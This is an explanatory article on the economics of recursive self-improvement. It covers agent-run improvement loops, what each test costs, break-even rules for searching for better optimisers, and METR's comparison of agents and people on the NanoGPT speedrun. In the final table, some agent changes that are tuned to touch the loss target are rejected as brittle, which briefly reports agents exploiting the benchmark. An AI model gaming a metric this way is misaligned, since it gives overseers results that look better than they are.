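# Recursive self-improvement: when cheap loops that tune optimisers pay, and when a larger training run pays more

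## What an improvement loop is and what it costs to run one

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI systems help make better AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design even better machines, and Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the term in the 2000s (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). AI companies now use agents (language models that write code, run it and act on the results) for much of their daily research, so RSI now costs them money.

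People disagree about how much feedback counts as recursive self-improvement. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found that some writers apply the term to any feedback from a model's abilities to later models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for a process that runs without people. Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RSIGym*, ask instead whether accepted changes carry over into later cycles of improvement. The broadest definition, which includes feedback of any strength, is the most practical because it leaves the strength to be measured. It is then a separate question whether feedback alone could keep progress speeding up without more staff or computers (self-sustaining acceleration).

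Much of this feedback happens through improvement loops. An improvement loop is a cycle of proposing a change, testing it, and keeping it if a measured score improves.

### What there is to improve

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, its weights, and training sets their values. During training the model reads a batch of text and predicts each next piece of it. The program then works out how wrong the predictions were (the loss) and in which direction each weight should move to reduce the loss. Those directions are the gradients. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights, and the simplest version fits on one line:

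new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Optimisers used in practice, such as AdamW and Muon, process the gradient further before subtracting it. A learned optimiser replaces the hand-written rule with a neural network trained for the job.

The learning rate in that formula is a hyperparameter, a setting that someone chooses before the run begins. Tuning a hyperparameter is very different from inventing an optimiser, though one loop may attempt both. Contestants have done both in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the least time. METR (2026) classes one contestant's change, which cut a setting from 30 to 15, as shallow, and the Muon optimiser as an idea that originated in the contest.

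Testing every such change on a large model would take too much compute, so researchers test changes on a smaller one, called a proxy model. Experimental compute is the computing time used for research runs whose weights never end up in a released model.

To compare changes of different kinds, one needs a common unit. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability:

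algorithmic efficiency = 1 / (compute needed to reach that level)

If a new optimiser reaches the same level with 10% less compute, efficiency rises by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 11%. Cunningham and colleagues report that the time needed to train a model to the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. They add that a fuller account would also cover a model's abilities on real tasks and how gains depend on scale, so the factor of 700 does not measure what a frontier company gained over the same years.

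### A loop at work

The best-known small loop is autoresearch, a program that Andrej Karpathy published in 2026. Its agent may edit only one file, the training script of a tiny language model. The agent reads the file, makes a change, such as raising the learning rate, and starts a five-minute training run. Each run is scored by validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode a byte of text it did not train on. Lower is better. If the score drops, the agent keeps the change and builds on it; otherwise, it restores the old file and tries something else. A writer for HackerNoon ran the loop overnight on a single H100, the Nvidia data-centre chip usually used as the unit of compute in this field.

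Fixing each run at five minutes makes different kinds of changes comparable. A change that speeds up each training step lets the model train on more text in that time, so it can be compared directly with a change that helps the model learn more from each text. The method isn't limited to language models. *Auto-MD-bench* (2026) applies the same rule of making one change at a time to medical tasks.

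Most trials in an improvement loop produce no improvement. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents try to improve three public training recipes, with no human intervention once the search had begun. The agents ran 1,197 trials and kept 45 changes. Another 592 trials ran properly but improved nothing, and the rest crashed, took too long, exceeded a size limit or missed an accuracy threshold. The agents therefore kept one change for about every 27 trials, so an improvement costs far more than a single trial.

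The number of trials per improvement depends on whether agents can see what was tried before. In one comparison of 200 trials each, agents that could read the shared record of earlier trials found 16 improvements, compared with 3 for agents that could not. Agents without the record ran into the same evaluation time limit on 61.5% of their trials, compared with 19% for agents with it. A text log costs almost nothing, and here it cut the number of trials per improvement from 67 to about 13.

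### What one test costs

Loops fall into cost tiers according to the price of one test. A loop is cheap if one test costs little compared with the training run it is meant to improve. Published sources more often report chips and hours than dollars. To convert these to dollars, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, uses the same range for the H100. The dollar figures below that are converted from chip-hours use this range and exclude salaries and the cost of the agent's own tokens.

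At the lowest level, a loop changes only the prompts and the scaffolding, the code that surrounds a model and gives it tools, while the weights stay fixed. In *EnvOpt* (2026), one agent revises the interface between a second agent and its tasks, runs the second agent, reads its cost and behaviour, and tries again. One benchmark run takes minutes. Meng and colleagues budgeted $500 of metered services per benchmark for a whole loop, covering every evaluation, model call and any fine-tuning. With that budget, Claude Opus 5, as the research agent, raised a smaller system's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, from 17.67% to 50.33%. Doubling the budget to $1,000 helped in three of the four cases they tried. They did not test whether the improved systems were better at research, so the result does not yet count as recursive progress under their own stricter definition.

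Training a tiny model costs only slightly more. Five minutes on one H100 costs 13 to 25 cents. Ning and colleagues' largest experiment used Parameter Golf, an OpenAI challenge to build the best language model that fits in 16 megabytes. Each trial may train for ten minutes on eight H100s, which costs $2 to $4, or up to twice that if evaluation takes its full ten minutes on the same chips. The agents kept 36 changes from 900 trials, so each kept change cost roughly $50 to $100 in training compute. A single agent completed only 2.26 trials an hour, about one every 27 minutes, because evaluation, queues and logging add to the ten minutes of training. Ten agents in parallel completed 18.15 an hour.

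Loops can also work on the training code, including kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on the chip. In one of Ning and colleagues' runs, an agent replaced a slow kernel in part of the model with a faster one, and later agents used the time saved to train on more text. Speed tests can be cheap. In their CIFAR-10 task, where the aim is to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, one run takes 26 seconds. The ten runs they used to calibrate the starting time take under five minutes and would cost 11 to 22 cents on one H100.

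Prices rise sharply for models with several billion weights, though *RSI-Master* (2026) still keeps them low. Each of its research runs on a 4-billion-weight model takes 12 hours on one H100, which costs $18 to $36, plus calls to outside models. Post-training turns a raw model into an assistant or a reasoning model, and doing it to the standard of a public release costs far more. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counts the chip-hours behind Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. One round of preference tuning (training on pairs of better and worse answers) for the 7-billion-weight assistant took 225 chip-hours, while the final post-training of the 32-billion-weight reasoning model took 96,561. Almost all of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model writes long practice answers, averaging over 10,000 tokens,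 and learns from the correct ones. Writing those answers took 87% of the energy, and the chips that do the learning sat idle about three quarters of the time.

The best-documented frontier training run, GPT-4.5, is already old. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. That puts the cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion, with the middle of both ranges giving around $430 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Current runs may well cost more, since Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

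| Cost tier | What changes | What one test costs | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and agent scaffolding | Instructions, tools and code around a fixed model | Part of a $500 budget for the whole loop (Meng and colleagues) | Minutes (*EnvOpt*) |
| Training tiny models | Training script, hyperparameters, optimiser | $0.13–$0.25 on one H100; $2–$8 on eight | 5–20 minutes, plus queues |
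| Kernels and training code | How the chips carry out the same training | $0.11–$0.22 for ten runs of a small image classifier, on one H100 | Under 5 minutes |
| Mid-sized validation runs and post-training | Data, rewards and training recipe of a model with billions of weights | $340–$675 for one preference-tuning run at 7 billion weights; $145,000–$290,000 for full post-training of a 32-billion reasoning model; $350,000–$700,000 to pretrain at 7 billion | Hours for a small fine-tuning run; Morrison and colleagues give chip-hours only for the others |
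| Frontier training run | The complete model | About $430 million for GPT-4.5, within a range of $130 million to $1.2 billion | 90–165 days |

A mid-range GPT-4.5 run would use as many chip-hours as about 2.6 billion of autoresearch's five-minute tests.

### Tokens, chips and people

The full cost of a loop includes the tokens that the agent reads and writes, the experimental compute, and human time. METR (2026) priced all three in dollars when it ran agents on the speedrun, with human labour at $150 an hour. Experiments made up around 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs. METR attributes some of this to its set-up, in which the agents had four H100 machines available the whole time and probably used them wastefully. Meng and colleagues charge for chips only while a job is running, so their compute share should be lower.

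The cost of the tokens is disputed. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, published by the philosopher Toby Ord in December 2025, examines the question using METR's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Longer horizons look less impressive if each hour of human-equivalent work also becomes more expensive. Ord therefore took a METR chart of performance against spending and, for each model, divided the cost of a task by the hours a person would need to do it.

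An agent's hourly cost depends heavily on how close it is to the limit of its abilities. At their most economical, the agents cost from 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) to $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3), compared with $120 an hour for a human software engineer. Near their limits, they cost much more. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord infers from this that part of METR's trend comes from rising spending.

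Ord calls his evidence moderate, and that seems about right. The sample is small, and newer models have since replaced every model in it. METR's prices for the OpenAI models were estimates, and he suspects they are several times too high. He did not plot hourly cost against release date, so the rise over time, which is the subject of his title, is only inferred from differences between models.

Ord's figures also support a much more optimistic view of agents when the work comes in short pieces. At their most cost-effective points, the models cost between 1/300 and 1/3 of the human rate. Ord reasonably objects that someone buying a task at the 50% horizon pays for a failure half the time. That objection is somewhat weaker in an improvement loop, because the test catches most failures and the agent tries again. If attempts succeed independently half the time, each success costs twice as much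 as an attempt, so $13 an hour becomes $26, still under a quarter of the engineer's rate.

Tokens can make up most of a loop's cost when each test is inexpensive, even if the tokens are cheap too. If an agent's tokens cost $13 per hour of equivalent human work, an edit that would take a person ten minutes costs about $2.20, roughly ten times as much as the five-minute training run that tests it. METR's figure of 70–90% for experiments' share of the cost therefore applies to loops with heavier tests or idle machines, and is too high for budgeting autoresearch.

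Spending on tokens inside the companies is growing quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher there was using more than $600 of inference a day by mid-August 2026, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reads the accompanying chart as showing close to zero in February and about $150 in June. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, an eight-hour human day costs $1,200, so the median researcher's agents cost about half as much as a human day, and the 90th-percentile researcher's agents cost nearly six times as much as a human day. OpenAI values the tokens at the prices its customers pay, and its own costs may be lower. It also counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and infrastructure staff.

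OpenAI also reports 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. This measures how long the agents ran, so it is not comparable with Ord's hours of completed human-equivalent work. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention from a researcher, so the work still takes human time.

### Where research compute goes

Final training runs take a small part of the research budget. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that about $500 million of this, or 10%, went to the final runs of released models. The total is based on press reports of documents shown to investors, which included projections for the last quarter, and on Epoch AI's guess that OpenAI was spreading its research costs over two years.

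Denain and Wu checked the pattern against two Chinese companies that had published their accounts before going public. Final training runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's figure depends on an uncertain estimate for one video model. Excluding that model's family lowers the figure to about 12%, which is a lower bound because the total still includes the experiments behind those models.

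Morrison and colleagues had better data, since they counted hours on their own cluster. Development took 82.2% of the 8.34 million chip-hours behind Olmo 3, including failed runs, hyperparameter searches and trials of different data, and final runs took 17.8%. For their earlier models, development took only about half. They attribute the increase to the growing number of training stages, each of which needs its own experiments. Pretraining, where the optimiser is used most, had the lowest development share at 68.5%, and every other stage exceeded 91%. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports that final training of the speech model Moshi took under 4% of its project's compute. Failed experiments took 10%, so most of the remainder was not simply wasted.

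These shares measure slightly different things. Epoch AI's remainder includes synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released, whereas Morrison and colleagues leave out data generation. Measuring in dollars or chip-hours also overstates experiments' share of the arithmetic, because experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, as Denain and Wu point out. Morrison and colleagues cite the same fact as making the gap larger, but it makes it smaller. Still, five quite different developers all used most of their research compute for something other than the final run.

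An optimiser that cut the cost of final training runs by 10% would have saved OpenAI about $50 million in 2024, or 1% of what it spent on research compute. It would have saved more if it also made experimental training runs cheaper.

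## Working out whether a cheap loop pays for itself

Many people doubt that AI will improve itself quickly, because training each new model is so expensive. The main way to get a much better large language model is to train a successor, which costs anything from tens of millions to billions of dollars. Early writers on the subject, including Yudkowsky, imagined a program that would find and rewrite the weak parts of its own source code, but nobody knows how to edit a model's billions of weights line by line. Each tenfold increase in compute also reduces the loss by less than the previous one did.

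Testing costs would severely slow self-improvement if every idea needed its own large test. Trying 3,000 designs at $2 million each would cost $6 billion, even before training the final model.

The usual reply compares a model's weights to a compiled program, and the scripts that define the model, prepare its data and run its training to the source code. Agents already edit those scripts in loops such as autoresearch, where a test costs cents. An agent that finds a better optimiser this way doesn't change its own weights, but it makes every model later trained with that optimiser cheaper to bring to the same level of performance. The search for the next improvement can continue without anyone training a successor to the agent.

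Both arguments hold up reasonably well because they concern different costs. A cheap loop makes it affordable to search for a better optimiser, but no model benefits until someone pays for a training run that uses the result. A 1% saving is worth more on a larger run, so the high price of training that sceptics cite is also a reason to spend money on the search.

Training also takes time, about three months for a frontier model according to *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought. The paper considers a future in which AI does all AI research, and estimates how many times the efficiency of AI software must double before the pace of progress doubles. Its central guess is five, though it could be as low as two or higher than ten. Accounting for retraining raises the central guess to six, because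 one extra doubling is used to shorten training. Once training is twice as efficient, a company can train an equally good model in half the time, provided the chips can still share the work efficiently. Retraining therefore makes acceleration take only about 20% longer.

Retraining slows progress much more in a spreadsheet model that Forethought built for the same note. In that model, companies automate research suddenly, while a training run still takes 100 days, and the runaway phase lasts about 16 months instead of five. If runs take 30 days at the start, retraining roughly doubles the duration. The slowdown therefore depends heavily on whether companies shorten their training runs before the acceleration begins, and all these figures rest on guesses about a situation that doesn't exist yet. Neither model counts improvements that need no retraining, such as better prompts and cheaper inference.

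Others disagree about how much the delay matters. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives it a larger role, arguing that capabilities can't grow towards infinity by a fixed date unless the time for one round of feedback shrinks towards zero. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, consider compute-heavy experiments as well as slow training, and find possible workarounds that could let progress keep accelerating anyway. Cunningham and colleagues list training compute and experiments among several possible bottlenecks but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

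### The break-even rule

A company deciding whether to run one loop can leave that dispute open. It needs five numbers:

- c, the cost of the loop, including all the failed trials
- v, the cost of validating the result on a larger model
- g, the gain the loop found, as the share of compute saved at small scale
- t, the transfer factor, or the share of that gain that remains in the large run
- C, the cost of the large run without the improvement

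The large run gets cheaper by g · t · C, so the loop pays if

g · t · C > c + v

Dividing both sides by g · t gives the break-even run, the smallest training budget at which the saving covers the cost:

break-even run = (c + v) / (g · t)

Suppose a loop costs $10,000 and finds a 1% gain before a $50 million training run. (All figures in these worked examples are illustrative.) If the whole gain transfers, it saves $500,000, or 50 times the cost of the search. If only a fifth transfers, it saves $100,000, or 10 times the cost. But a careful company will want to test the change on a bigger model before risking $50 million. If that test costs $200,000, the loop makes a net $290,000 with full transfer and loses $110,000 with a transfer factor of 0.2.

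| Case | Saving on a $50m run | Search and validation | Result | Break-even run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transfer, no validation | $500,000 | $10,000 | +$490,000 | $1m |
| Full transfer, validated | $500,000 | $210,000 | +$290,000 | $21m |
| Transfer of 0.2, no validation | $100,000 | $10,000 | +$90,000 | $5m |
| Transfer of 0.2, validated | $100,000 | $210,000 | −$110,000 | $105m |
| Ten gains with transfer of 0.2, validated together | $1,000,000 | $300,000 | +$700,000 | $15m |

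In the losing case, even a free loop would lose $100,000, because the validation run costs $200,000 and the improvement saves only $100,000. Validating ten such gains in a single run would make the loops pay for themselves. The ten loops would cost $100,000 in total and the validation run would still cost $200,000, but the combined saving would be about $1 million.

Joint validation measures only the total effect, so it can miss a harmful change among nine good ones. Changes that worked separately may also interfere with each other. If the total gain is smaller than expected, the company has to split the batch and pay for more tests. With $700,000 of profit from ten gains, it could pay for three extra validation runs and still come out ahead.

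Validation can also cost far more than $200,000. METR notes that a new pretraining algorithm's effect on a frontier model may become clear only after millions of dollars of training. If validation costs $2 million and the transfer factor is 0.2, a single 1% gain would need a training run of about $1 billion to break even, while ten such gains together would need a run of $105 million. METR expects post-training and inference improvements to be cheaper to check, and small trial runs can substitute for full-scale tests of pretraining changes.

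Skipping validation altogether always looks better in the table, because the table leaves out the chance that an untested change damages the large run. If such a change has a 4% chance of making a $50 million run 10% more expensive, the expected damage is $200,000, which would just cover the cost of a validation run that reliably caught the problem. A change to the optimiser can ruin a run completely, so skipping the test is much riskier than it would be for, say, a faster data loader.

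The rule so far covers one training run, but a developer can use an improved optimiser for many. C should then be the total cost of all later runs that use the improvement, including experimental runs, which take up much of a developer's research compute. If the company in the losing case planned four $50 million runs instead of one, its single gain would save $400,000 against a cost of $210,000. This reuse is the main financial argument for working on optimisers. The savings last only until the company replaces the optimiser or changes its models so much that the gain disappears.

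### Splitting a budget between search and training

A company can apply the break-even rule only once it knows a loop's result, but before starting it has to decide how much of its budget, if any, to spend on searching.

Suppose it has a budget B and spends c of it on search, leaving B − c for the training run. Suppose also that efficiency grows as c^r, where r is an elasticity: spending 1% more on search raises efficiency by about r percent. The amount of effective training the company gets is the efficiency multiplied by the compute it can still afford:

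effective training = c^r × (B − c)

To find the best c, consider spending 1% more on search. That takes 1% of c away from training. In return, it makes the remaining training r percent more efficient, which is worth r percent of B − c. More search pays as long as the gain exceeds the cost, so the best point is where they are equal:

c = r × (B − c), and therefore c = B × r/(1 + r)

With r = 0.1 and a budget of 100, the company should spend about 9 on search and 91 on training. The exact split matters little. Spending 5 on search instead of 9 lowers effective training by under 2%, and spending 18 lowers it by about 4%.

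Reuse changes the answer a lot. If later runs worth L will benefit from the same search, the efficiency gain applies to B − c + L, and the best spending on search becomes

c = (B + L) × r/(1 + r)

With the same r and budget, and later runs worth 300, the best amount to spend on search is about 36, four times the amount for a single run. The current model then gets about 20% less effective training than it would have with 9 spent on search, but later models get about 15% more, and the total across all runs rises by about 7%. A company that needs its next model to beat a competitor's might reasonably reject that trade-off.

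Some of the formula's assumptions are doubtful, and the most serious problem is that it assumes no earlier search. Companies have worked on training efficiency for years, and if efficiency depends on total spending to date, that past work lowers the return on new work. If the company had already spent 20 on search before this budget began, the best amount to spend on new search would fall from 36 to about 18. For a single run with no reuse, it would fall from 9 to zero.

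Poor transfer has a similar effect. If only a fifth of each gain carries over to the larger scale, the useful elasticity drops from 0.1 to about 0.02, and the best share to spend on search for a single run drops to about 2%. The formula also leaves out the fixed cost of validation, so a small programme may not be worth starting.

The assumption about diminishing returns matters just as much. METR estimated that each 1% improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun cost very roughly $2,500 of human labour, and that this cost stayed surprisingly steady as the record fell. METR doubts that the cost would hold steady over a wider range, and expects the relationship over a long stretch of progress to look more like the power law used here, so a budget shouldn't assume a constant cost. If the cost did stay constant forever, the best plan for someone with $50 million would be to keep searching until only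 $250,000 remained for training, since 1% of $250,000 is $2,500.

Finally, progress is uneven. A team may search for months without finding anything useful and then invent an optimiser like Muon. The formula describes average returns over many attempts, so it suits a large research programme better than a single loop.

### Why running the agent twice does not double the gain

A constant elasticity describes people better than it describes agents. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares the possible improvements to an algorithm to apples on a tree. People can reach all the apples but pick slowly, while an agent is like a robot that picks quickly and cheaply but reaches only the low branches. The low apples are the improvements within the agent's abilities, which may include some that are hard for a person.

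Let λ be the share of apples that the agent can reach. For each dollar spent, the agent finds unpicked apples within its reach at a rate a, and people find unpicked apples anywhere on the tree at a lower rate h. After spending x_A on agents and x_H on people, the share of apples still on the tree is

λ · e^(−h·x_H − a·x_A) + (1 − λ) · e^(−h·x_H)

The first term covers the easy improvements, which both agents and people can find. The second covers the hard ones, which only people can find, so it doesn't include spending on agents.

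In an example with invented numbers, there are 100 possible improvements, and agents can reach 40 of them. For every $1,000 spent on agents, they find half of the remaining improvements they can reach. For every $1,000 spent on people, they find about 5% of all remaining improvements.

| Total spending | Found by agents alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 20 | 5 |
| $2,000 | 30 | 10 |
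| $3,000 | 35 | 14 |
| $5,000 | 39 | 22 |
| $10,000 | 40 | 39 |
| $20,000 | 40 | 63 |

Agents win easily at small budgets but lose at large ones. The totals cross at about $10,200, and METR calls the budget where this happens the expenditure horizon.

The table also shows why an agent that beats a person at $1,000 isn't worth running repeatedly. The first $1,000 finds 20 improvements. The second finds only 10, because the first run has already found half of those the agent can reach, and the third finds 5. Two weeks of a person's work would find nearly twice as many as one week, because people have found only a small share of the improvements they can reach. Cunningham and Shetty conclude that an agent's advantage depends heavily on how much agents have already worked on the same code. Earlier human work doesn't change the comparison in their model, because it removes the improvements agents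 can reach and those they can't in equal proportion.

A sensible buyer stops paying for agents well before $10,200. After $3,000 of agent spending, 65 improvements remain, of which the agent can reach 5. Another $1,000 on agents would find 2 or 3 of those, while $1,000 on people would find about 3 of the 65. The best moment to switch is where the next dollar finds equally much either way, which in this example comes at about $3,100. In general, the amount to spend on agents is

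(1/a) · ln[ λ(a − h) / ((1 − λ)h) ]

as long as agents find more per dollar than people at the start, which requires λa > h. The total budget doesn't appear in this formula. With $10,000, the buyer should spend $3,100 on agents and $6,900 on people, and would find about 54 improvements, compared with 40 from agents alone or 39 from people alone. With $100,000, the agents would still get $3,100.

The same point gives a measure of what the agent is worth. *Metrics of Agent Ability* (Cunningham, 2026) defines the expenditure saving as the largest difference between what people would have to spend to reach a given score and what the agent spent to reach it. In the example, people would need about $8,700 to find the 35 improvements that agents find for $3,100, so the agent saves $5,600. This saving is little more than half the expenditure horizon, so someone who used the horizon to set a budget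 would overstate the agent's value.

As Cunningham notes, the calculation should also include the cost of experiments, since leaving it out can badly distort the choice. If including experiments doubled the agents' cost per improvement from the figure assumed above, the buyer would spend about $4,000 on them, find 30 improvements instead of 35, and save only $3,100.

The model's overall pattern matches RE-Bench, a 2024 set of AI research tasks on which agents outperformed people at low budgets and fell behind at high ones. Its numbers are much less certain. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents in March 2026 could add about a week's worth of professional work to a well-optimised algorithm, but elsewhere in the same article they say about a month.

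The model also leaves out the most common way of working, in which people use agents as assistants. It treats every apple as equally valuable and independent, but a human discovery such as a new optimiser often creates a batch of settings for agents to tune. If that happens regularly, alternating between people and agents makes more sense than switching once. If agents become able to reach every apple and remain cheaper, there is no reason to switch back to people.

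Each stronger model raises λ, which makes it worth rerunning an old loop on code that an earlier agent could no longer improve. Cunningham and Shetty expect progress to jump with each new generation and then return to human work, although frequent releases would smooth out the jumps. They also suspect that agents will find fewer easy gains in pretraining than in prompts and scaffolding, because testing whether a pretraining change works at scale is slow and expensive. An agent can get quick results by tuning an optimiser on a proxy model, but only part of the gain may carry over to the large run.

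## Measuring what a dollar buys from people and from agents

The apple-picking example used invented numbers. In July 2026 METR published real ones, from running agents on the NanoGPT speedrun and comparing their gains with people's. The best agent was better value than a person for budgets up to about $3,300. That figure depends on a rough estimate of what human work costs and on a great deal of checking.

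### The NanoGPT speedrun

Speedrun contestants train their models on eight H100s, and the clock stops when the loss on held-out web text reaches 3.28. According to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, the main track allows about 124 million active weights per token, roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2. Contestants may change almost everything else, including the architecture, optimiser, hyperparameters and kernels. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 38 contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

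Each record comes with its code, so readers can see what changed and how much time it saved. In April 2026 METR classified the first 77 records, which together made training 31 times faster. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work a factor of 3, and ideas invented in the contest a factor of 1.6. Contestants spent the first months catching up with published research. Only one of the first 20 records, the Muon optimiser, was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

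Most of the speedup came from fairly ordinary changes. Those that METR rated shallow or moderate account for a factor of about 21, and the deep ideas account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. One contestant gained 30% mainly by switching to a newly released library for attention, the operation that lets a model relate each word to earlier ones. Contest times understate Muon's value, though, because developers have since used it to train much larger models, such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

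The speedrun suits this kind of measurement because it has a single score and one test takes under two minutes. Progress has come in many small steps, so it makes sense to ask what another day of work usually yields. The contributors can also still be asked how long they worked. The main drawback is the model's small size. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* warns that the contest misses effects that depend on scale, and also that contestants exploit its rules.

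Four of the contest's 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person, and METR rated none of them as deep. The most interesting came from Station, an agent system built by Dualverse AI, which found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings for months. Recent human records looked about as deep, so these four are weak evidence that agents have shallower ideas. The list of records also omits failed attempts and what the successful ones cost, so METR had to run the agents itself to find out what a dollar buys.

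### What a person's work costs

METR interviewed two human contributors who had set about 30% of the records between them. They estimated that six of those records took them 5 to 40 hours each. The total was 142 hours for a combined speedup of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. Most of the time went into ideas that failed. One contributor spent about 20 hours looking for the idea behind a 0.7% gain, then a few more tuning it. The five-hour record was a one-line change based on an existing paper.

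Six records are a small sample, so METR also gave Claude Opus 4.6 the code changes, discussions and timing logs for the records. It asked the model to estimate how long one experienced engineer would have needed for each, noting that a short edit can hide weeks of failed experiments. The model's estimates averaged 13 hours per record and 10 hours per 1%. For the six records covered by the interviews, its total was 37% below the total from the interviews, so METR multiplied its estimates by 1.58. The result is about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounds to the $2,500 used earlier.

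By the same method, the whole contest took about 1,650 hours, or $250,000 of labour. The first $50,000 went on the early records, when borrowed techniques meant that each 1% cut in training time cost only about $200. At $2,500 each, the remaining $200,000 would pay for 80 more cuts of 1%, which compound to 55%. This is close to the 57% that contestants achieved over that period.

Economists usually expect each further improvement to cost more than the last. METR uses a standard model of research, in which

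growth rate of efficiency = R × A^(−β)

Here R is research effort, A is the efficiency reached so far, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β were 1, doubling efficiency would halve the progress from an hour of work. Between the 3-minute and 1.5-minute records, the speed doubled while the cost of a 1% gain stayed about the same, so 2^β is about 1 and β is about 0.

That result would matter a lot if it held elsewhere, but the evidence for it is weak, as METR says. It relies heavily on the judge's estimates, which show no trend from earlier records to later ones. A judge that reads mostly finished code can easily miss a growing number of failed ideas. The two contributors agreed that their effort per gain had been stable, but they said good ideas were getting scarcer while their own tools and intuition were improving, an advantage newcomers wouldn't have.

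The price of $2,500 is probably too low. Three of the six records drew on outside papers, and the estimate doesn't include the work that went into those papers. It also leaves out time spent thinking and talking between records, which one contributor put at around 500 hours over the year, or about 28 hours for each of his 18 records. The interviews gave an average of 24 hours of direct work per record, so including the background time could roughly double the cost. But METR's main text mentions "several days" of such thinking, so the 500 hours may be a loose guess. The estimate also excludes people who tried but never set a record, though this may matter less because the top ten contributors produced 90% of the speedup.

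The correction to the judge's estimates is also uncertain. For one record, the contributor reported 40 hours and the judge estimated about 7. METR's 95% interval for the correction factor runs from 1.07 to 2.62. That uncertainty alone puts the price of a 1% gain anywhere from about $1,600 to $3,900.

METR includes computing costs for agents but not for people, though this makes little difference to the comparison. One contributor spent about $3,000 on computing for 18 records, or under $170 each, while 24 hours of labour costs $3,600. "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," a contributor said.

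### What the agents achieved

To find the expenditure horizon, METR needed one curve of gain against spending for people and another for agents. The human curve is a straight line that rises by 1% for every $2,500. For the agent curve, METR ran six models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.8, starting from record 78, which dates from March 2026 and has a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days, and the software running it prompted it to continue whenever it stopped too early.

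Most of the money went on experiments, because each agent had 32 H100s throughout. At the rental prices used earlier, those chips cost about $5,800 to $11,500 for five days, whether or not the experiments are useful.

METR then re-ran the agents' solutions to check them and found that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had improved nothing. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300, with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 well ahead of the other two.

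| | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup after re-running | About 1.5% | About 1% |
| Horizon if people charge $1,000 per 1% | $120 | $160 |
| Horizon if people charge $2,500 per 1% | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| Horizon if people charge $10,000 per 1% | $14,400 | $9,400 |
| Share of the speedup worth merging | About 60% | About 50% |

The horizon depends heavily on the price of human work. For Opus 4.8, it is 120 times as large at the highest price as at the lowest, and the two models' ranking reverses at the lowest price. The $14,400 figure exceeds the $10,000 limit for a run, so it presumably rests on the assumption that the agent would have found nothing more.

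Dividing each horizon by the human price gives the agent's gain up to that point. Opus 4.8 had gained 0.12% after $120, 1.32% after $3,300 and 1.44% by the end. Once the agent stops finding improvements, the horizon is its total gain multiplied by the price of human work, and the agent's own costs hardly affect it. If Opus 4.8 had found its entire 1.44% at no cost, its horizon would have risen only from $3,300 to $3,600.

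A more efficient set-up would therefore save money without raising the horizon much, as METR also concludes. The saving could be large. The full run cost up to $10,000, but a person would have produced the same 1.5% for about $3,750. With $10,000, a person would have found about 4%.

METR asked the speedrun's maintainer which of the agents' changes he would accept into the contest's code. These were the larger ones, with METR's estimates from before the final re-runs:

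| Change | Agent | Estimated speedup | Maintainer's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer training steps, with a larger share spent on long texts | Opus 4.8 | 0.6–0.8% | Merge, good |
| Looking back over less text late in training | Opus 4.8 | 0.6% | Merge, less general |
| Training past the planned end until the loss touches the target | Opus 4.8 | 0.55% | Reject, brittle |
| Averaging the output layer's weights for the final test | GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | Merge, good |
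| Freezing part of the model just before the target | GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | Reject, brittle |
| Faster loading of training text | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | Merge, good |

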